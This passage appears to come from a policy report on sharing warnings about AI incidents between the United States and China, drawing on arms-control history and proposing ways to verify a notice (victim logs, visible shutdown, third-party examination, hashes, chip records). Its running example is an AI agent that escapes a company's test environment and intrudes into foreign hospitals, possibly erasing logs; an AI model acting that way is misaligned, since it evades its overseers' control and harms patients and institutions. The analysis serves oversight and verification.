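The trade-off is more severe when inspectors need to look closely and when other secrets are nearby. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because spies could count the hulls in the dockyards. They never managed to limit aircraft, because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. The British Admiralty also feared that inspectors would discover how little war material Britain had, which the First Lord called the "bareness of the cupboard". He and his colleagues worried that France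 would then stop believing Britain's promise to defend it.

Well-designed monitoring can ease the trade-off. In the early 1980s the United States proposed that American and Soviet inspectors be allowed to visit any missile-related site at any time, then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. For the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, it suggested monitoring a single production site with a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the site was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Both governments accepted that some cheating could still go unnoticed. Soviet leaders had also concluded that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Some of the secrecy around AI failures may have similar motives.

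### Iraq before 2003

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons under inspection. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it hoped to restart them once sanctions ended. It had no such weapons when the United States invaded in 2003, but it had never let inspectors see enough to be sure of that.

American intelligence could not answer the question from outside Iraq. It had missed much of Iraq's nuclear programme before the war, and inspectors learned how much Iraq was still hiding only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family quarrel. Because Iraq was so good at concealment, the lack of evidence did not reassure analysts.

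To convince outsiders that Iraq had disarmed, inspectors would have had to search the presidential palaces and question the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the same office guarded him. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In recordings that American forces captured, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

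A better-known explanation is that Saddam left his weapons status ambiguous to deter Iran. After his capture, he told an FBI interviewer that he had worried about showing Iran how weak Iraq was. Coe and Vaynman reject this explanation, citing work by Gregory Koblentz that found no evidence for it and a good deal against it. Saddam's statement is some evidence for it, although he was a poor witness because he was a prisoner explaining a war he had lost. But Iraqi officials obstructed inspectors mostly at the palaces and security offices, which fits a fear of assassination better than an attempt to bluff Iran. Under either explanation, Saddam had a reason to resist openness other than hiding weapons.

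American officials mostly took Iraq's refusals as proof of guilt. Coe and Vaynman believe that if inspections had not threatened the regime, Iraq would have opened up and war would not have followed. Lindley (2006), in *Promoting Peace with Information*, is more doubtful, judging that nothing the inspectors did in the final months was likely to change the Bush administration's course. Officials could easily make the same mistake with AI. To a frightened minister, a company that withholds an agent's logs to protect its training methods will look much like one that withholds them to protect a spy agency.

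### A notice, a test result and a data centre

Warnings require much less of states than arms agreements do, since no state has to promise to stop building anything. With both, though, it matters whether the receiver can check the claim and what else the disclosure reveals.

An incident notice can be believable without revealing much. The notice in the hospital example gave the address of a rented server, which Chinese technicians could look for in their own records. It revealed a hole in an American company's test environment, but one the company would be closing anyway. The other side can see the damage without an inspection, as it could with the battleships, but it has to rely on the sender's account of the instructions that led to the damage.

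Test results are harder to share. If a navy reports that its drone kept to its limits in 98% of trials, a rival cannot confirm the figure, because the navy chose the trials and may have left out the bad ones. The full results would be more convincing but could help an enemy. The problem is smaller for a commercially available model, because a rival can buy access and run its own tests.

Access to a model or a data centre would give inspectors the most information, but it would also create the greatest security risks. Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model. A data centre may also hold other customers' records and government work, and a visitor could note which power and cooling equipment to attack. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how arms control fares when a technology has both civilian and military uses. AI chips are a difficult case because the same racks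 can serve a hospital or an air force, and an inspector can't tell which by looking at them. Rivals could probably exchange incident notices safely today, and in some cases test results, but open access to their best models seems out of reach.

### When publicity makes a crisis worse

A disclosure that gives away no military secrets can still do harm, depending on who hears it. The political scientists Bernard Finel and Kristin Lord studied seven crises, from the War of 1812 to the Sino-Soviet border dispute of 1969. They judged that neither side wanted war in any of them, but four led to war. Openness often made the crisis worse, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Too Much Information*, which summarises their 1999 article.

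Before the June 1967 war, Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, could follow Israel's politics in the press. Reporters emphasised the most belligerent statements and the public's divisions over how to respond. Nasser concluded that he could safely prolong the crisis, and he had so much material that he could find support for whatever he already believed. In 1898, when Britain and France quarrelled over the upper Nile, newspapers in both countries also emphasised threats and downplayed conciliatory remarks. Officials still kept up secret exchanges, and France eventually gave way.

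Seven crises cannot show how many others openness prevented, because disputes that governments settle early never become crises. *What you don't know can hurt you*, a statistical study covering 1982 to 1999, argues that governments more open to foreign journalists are less likely to start conflicts. But such governments also tend to differ from closed ones in other ways, so it's hard to isolate the effect of openness.

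In *Secret Wars*, Austin Carson, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, asks why a state would keep its enemy's secrets. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones. American intelligence knew, but Washington said nothing for decades, according to Lawfare's review of the book. Shulsky (2019), another review, gives two reasons. Publicity would have stirred up hawks at home, who might have demanded victory at any cost, and silence let each government signal that it wanted to keep the war small. Carson does not present these reasons as a "master cause" of wartime secrecy, according to Hudson Institute's *Secret Wars*, and governments also hide their forces for simpler reasons, such as surprise.

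Carnegie and Carson (2018), in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, apply similar reasoning to broken rules. News of one violation can encourage others, because governments may decide that cheating is common and carries little shame, or may feel threatened by the violator and break the rule in self-defence. In their model, an enforcing state discovers that one country has cheated and must decide whether to tell another. It reveals the violation if it can probably stop the cheating, and otherwise keeps quiet so that the second country does not follow the first.

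Carnegie and Carson find this pattern in declassified American records on nuclear proliferation. They add that if an enforcer hides too many violations, other states may stop trusting it to enforce the rules. Publishing AI incidents might have similar effects. A government that read about dozens of escapes from a rival's laboratories could decide that nobody takes containment seriously, or that it needs more hacking agents of its own. But the comparison is loose, because an AI accident usually breaks no international rule.

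### When sharing information calmed people

Lindley tested the more hopeful view of openness on the Concert of Europe, the great powers' system of meetings after the Napoleonic Wars, and on four UN peacekeeping missions. Sharing information helped moderately in many cases and seldom did harm.

The clearest success was in Cambodia, where the UN organised an election in 1993 after years of civil war. Some people believed the pencils in the polling booths contained radio beacons that would reveal how they had voted. The UN's own radio station repeatedly explained that the ballot was secret, and about 90% of eligible voters turned out. Some 16,000 peacekeepers were also there to reassure voters, so the turnout was not due to the station alone.

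UN inspectors on the Golan Heights achieved less, because Israel and Syria already watched each other closely. In Cyprus, the rules allowed soldiers to repair fortifications but not to strengthen them, and the two communities argued over which the soldiers were doing. Each side was so suspicious that a UN report might not reassure it, whatever the report contained.

Lindley concludes that information reduces people's fears only when those fears are mistaken but not so entrenched that no fact will change them. It also helps if people have few good sources of their own. The United States and China have excellent spies, but neither can see much of what happens inside the other's AI laboratories, so each could learn something new from a notice. Their mutual suspicion may be the harder obstacle, as suspicion was in Cyprus.

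Openness among the Concert's members mostly helped them threaten one another more efficiently. At several points this raised the odds of war, though the threats also helped settle the crises. In January 1815 Britain, Austria and France made a secret alliance against Russia and Prussia. By Lindley's account, the British foreign secretary told the tsar about it the next day, and Russia then made Prussia back down. Lindley also gives a case where less information was better. When Henry Kissinger mediated between Syria and Israel in 1974, he filtered and slowed what each side heard from the other, which almost certainly helped prevent deadlock.

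Much of the evidence against openness concerns public disclosure. Finel and Lord blame the noise of newspapers and domestic politics, and private exchanges helped in 1898. The leaders Carson studied hid the Soviet pilots from their publics, though both governments knew about them. Carnegie and Carson's argument concerns disclosure to other states, so it could apply to a confidential briefing of allies as well as to a press release. Lindley's evidence covers both public and private communication, since the UN broadcast to all of Cambodia while the Concert's diplomats met in private. Frank private messages aggravated some of the Concert's crises and might have deadlocked Kissinger's mediation, but those messages were threats and negotiating demands rather than facts about an accident.

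In the hospital case, this favours notifying Beijing privately and giving ministers time to decide what to say in public. Patients and staff would soon start talking, but even a few hours would let ministers hear the explanation before journalists asked how they planned to retaliate.

### Ways to check an AI warning

The ministers would still have to decide whether to believe the notice. An attacker could make a bare statement almost as easily as an honest sender could, so the sender needs evidence that an attacker would find difficult or damaging to supply.

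The quickest check uses the victim's logs. The sender lists the times of the intrusion, the network addresses, the commands the agent ran and the files it left behind, and the victim's technicians look for them. The evidence is strongest when the sender reveals an intrusion the victim had not found, because an attacker would rarely point out a foothold it still wanted to use. A match proves less when the victim already knows about the damage, since an attacker could describe its own work just as accurately. The check fails if the agent erased the logs.

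In a visible shutdown, the sender announces that the agent will stop at, say, 12:20 a.m., and the victim watches the traffic end. This proves only that the sender controls the agent. An attacker that had finished its work could also do this, but an honest sender that had lost control of the agent could not.

A third party could examine the full logs, rerun the agent in the same test and report only whether the company's account is accurate. Coe and Vaynman point out that a trusted outside monitor would in principle avoid the trade-off, because it could see everything but reveal only one answer. But each side has to trust the monitor to report honestly and keep out the other side's spies, and the CIA's use of the Iraq inspections shows why a government might hesitate. An examination would also take days or weeks, so it would be more useful for the final account than on the first night.

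Records of computing use could show whose account rented which machines and when, which would help establish that the agent came from a company's test and not from a government network. The company could forge its logs, but it can make later tampering detectable by sending a hash with its first notice. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file gives a different code. If the company sends a separate hash for each page of its logs, it can release a few pages weeks later, and Beijing can check that nobody has altered them since the first notice. The hashes cannot show that the logs were accurate when the company computed them.

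More ambitious ideas rely on the chips. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally save a copy of the model they are training, so that inspectors could later check a developer's account of its training runs. Mauricio Baker and colleagues reviewed this and other approaches in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) and cautioned that many of the technologies did not yet exist or had not been rigorously tested. Most of this research is about checking how developers train large models, not reconstructing what one agent did on one night.

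| Check | Already in use | Still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's logs | Routine in cybersecurity; the Australian agency tested OpenAI's claims against its own systems | An agreed US-China format for the details |
| Visible shutdown | Halt controls inside companies, such as OpenAI's | Announcing a shutdown so that a foreign victim can watch |
| Third-party examination | Outside testing and investigation, with the developer's consent | An examiner that Washington and Beijing both accept |
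| Computing records | Cloud companies' account records; ordinary hashes | Chip records that a rival state could trust |

### Deception, spying and bargaining

The most serious objection is that a rival could attach a false explanation to true evidence. Suppose an intelligence service deliberately sends a company's agent into the hospitals, then reports an accident and supplies the genuine logs. Every technical detail would match, and none of the four checks can rule out an official order. The rival might also offer a repair that creates a new vulnerability, or ask the victim to block an address that its hospitals depend on.

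Receivers can limit the damage from a deceptive notice by restricting what they do in response. Ministers might delay retaliation for a day if a notice matches the logs, but they need not lower their defences, and their technicians can test any repair on an isolated machine first. The deception would also become less effective with repetition, since few people would believe a third supposed accident that benefited the same government. But a single deception could be enough just before an invasion, so ministers who see troops massing should give a software explanation much less weight.

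A rival could also use the channel to learn about weaknesses. Suppose an American agent entered 15 hospitals and Beijing replies that it has found traces in 11. American analysts then know that at least some of the other four have poor monitoring. China might likewise learn from regular notes about minor faults which kinds of American test environment leak. Coe and Vaynman quote a 1951 CIA report on disarmament that described the same tradeoff: more thorough inspection would leave less room for Soviet concealment but increase the risk of "sensitive disclosures by the US".

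Some of this loss is avoidable. The victim can check its logs in private and confirm only that it received the message, and companies can hold back routine notes until they have fixed the fault. The remaining loss also looks smaller compared with what companies have already published about their agents' misbehaviour. This comparison does not apply to military systems, because no company publishes their failures.

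Another objection is that China could demand concessions for keeping the line open, such as looser controls on chips. Karson and Koh think that shared fear is the best protection against such demands, and they see some signs of that fear. Anthropic's limited release of its Mythos model caused concern in both countries, and Xi has singled out "technological loss of control" as a danger. American sceptics also argue that talks encourage accommodation and that any agreement would bind the United States more tightly than China, which has a poor record of keeping its promises, including a 2015 cybersecurity deal. Stokes and Remler reply in a CNAS article that diplomats can use talks to deliver firm messages, and that the United States already has a published policy on military AI to explain and defend.

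Washington could also make the channel less useful as a bargaining chip by sending notices about American systems whether or not Beijing did the same. Closing the line would then mainly deprive Chinese hospitals and banks of warnings. Beijing would keep some leverage, because Americans would still want to hear about Chinese failures. Since Bessent also negotiates on trade, Chinese officials could likewise reasonably fear that he will one day ask for something in return for a warning.
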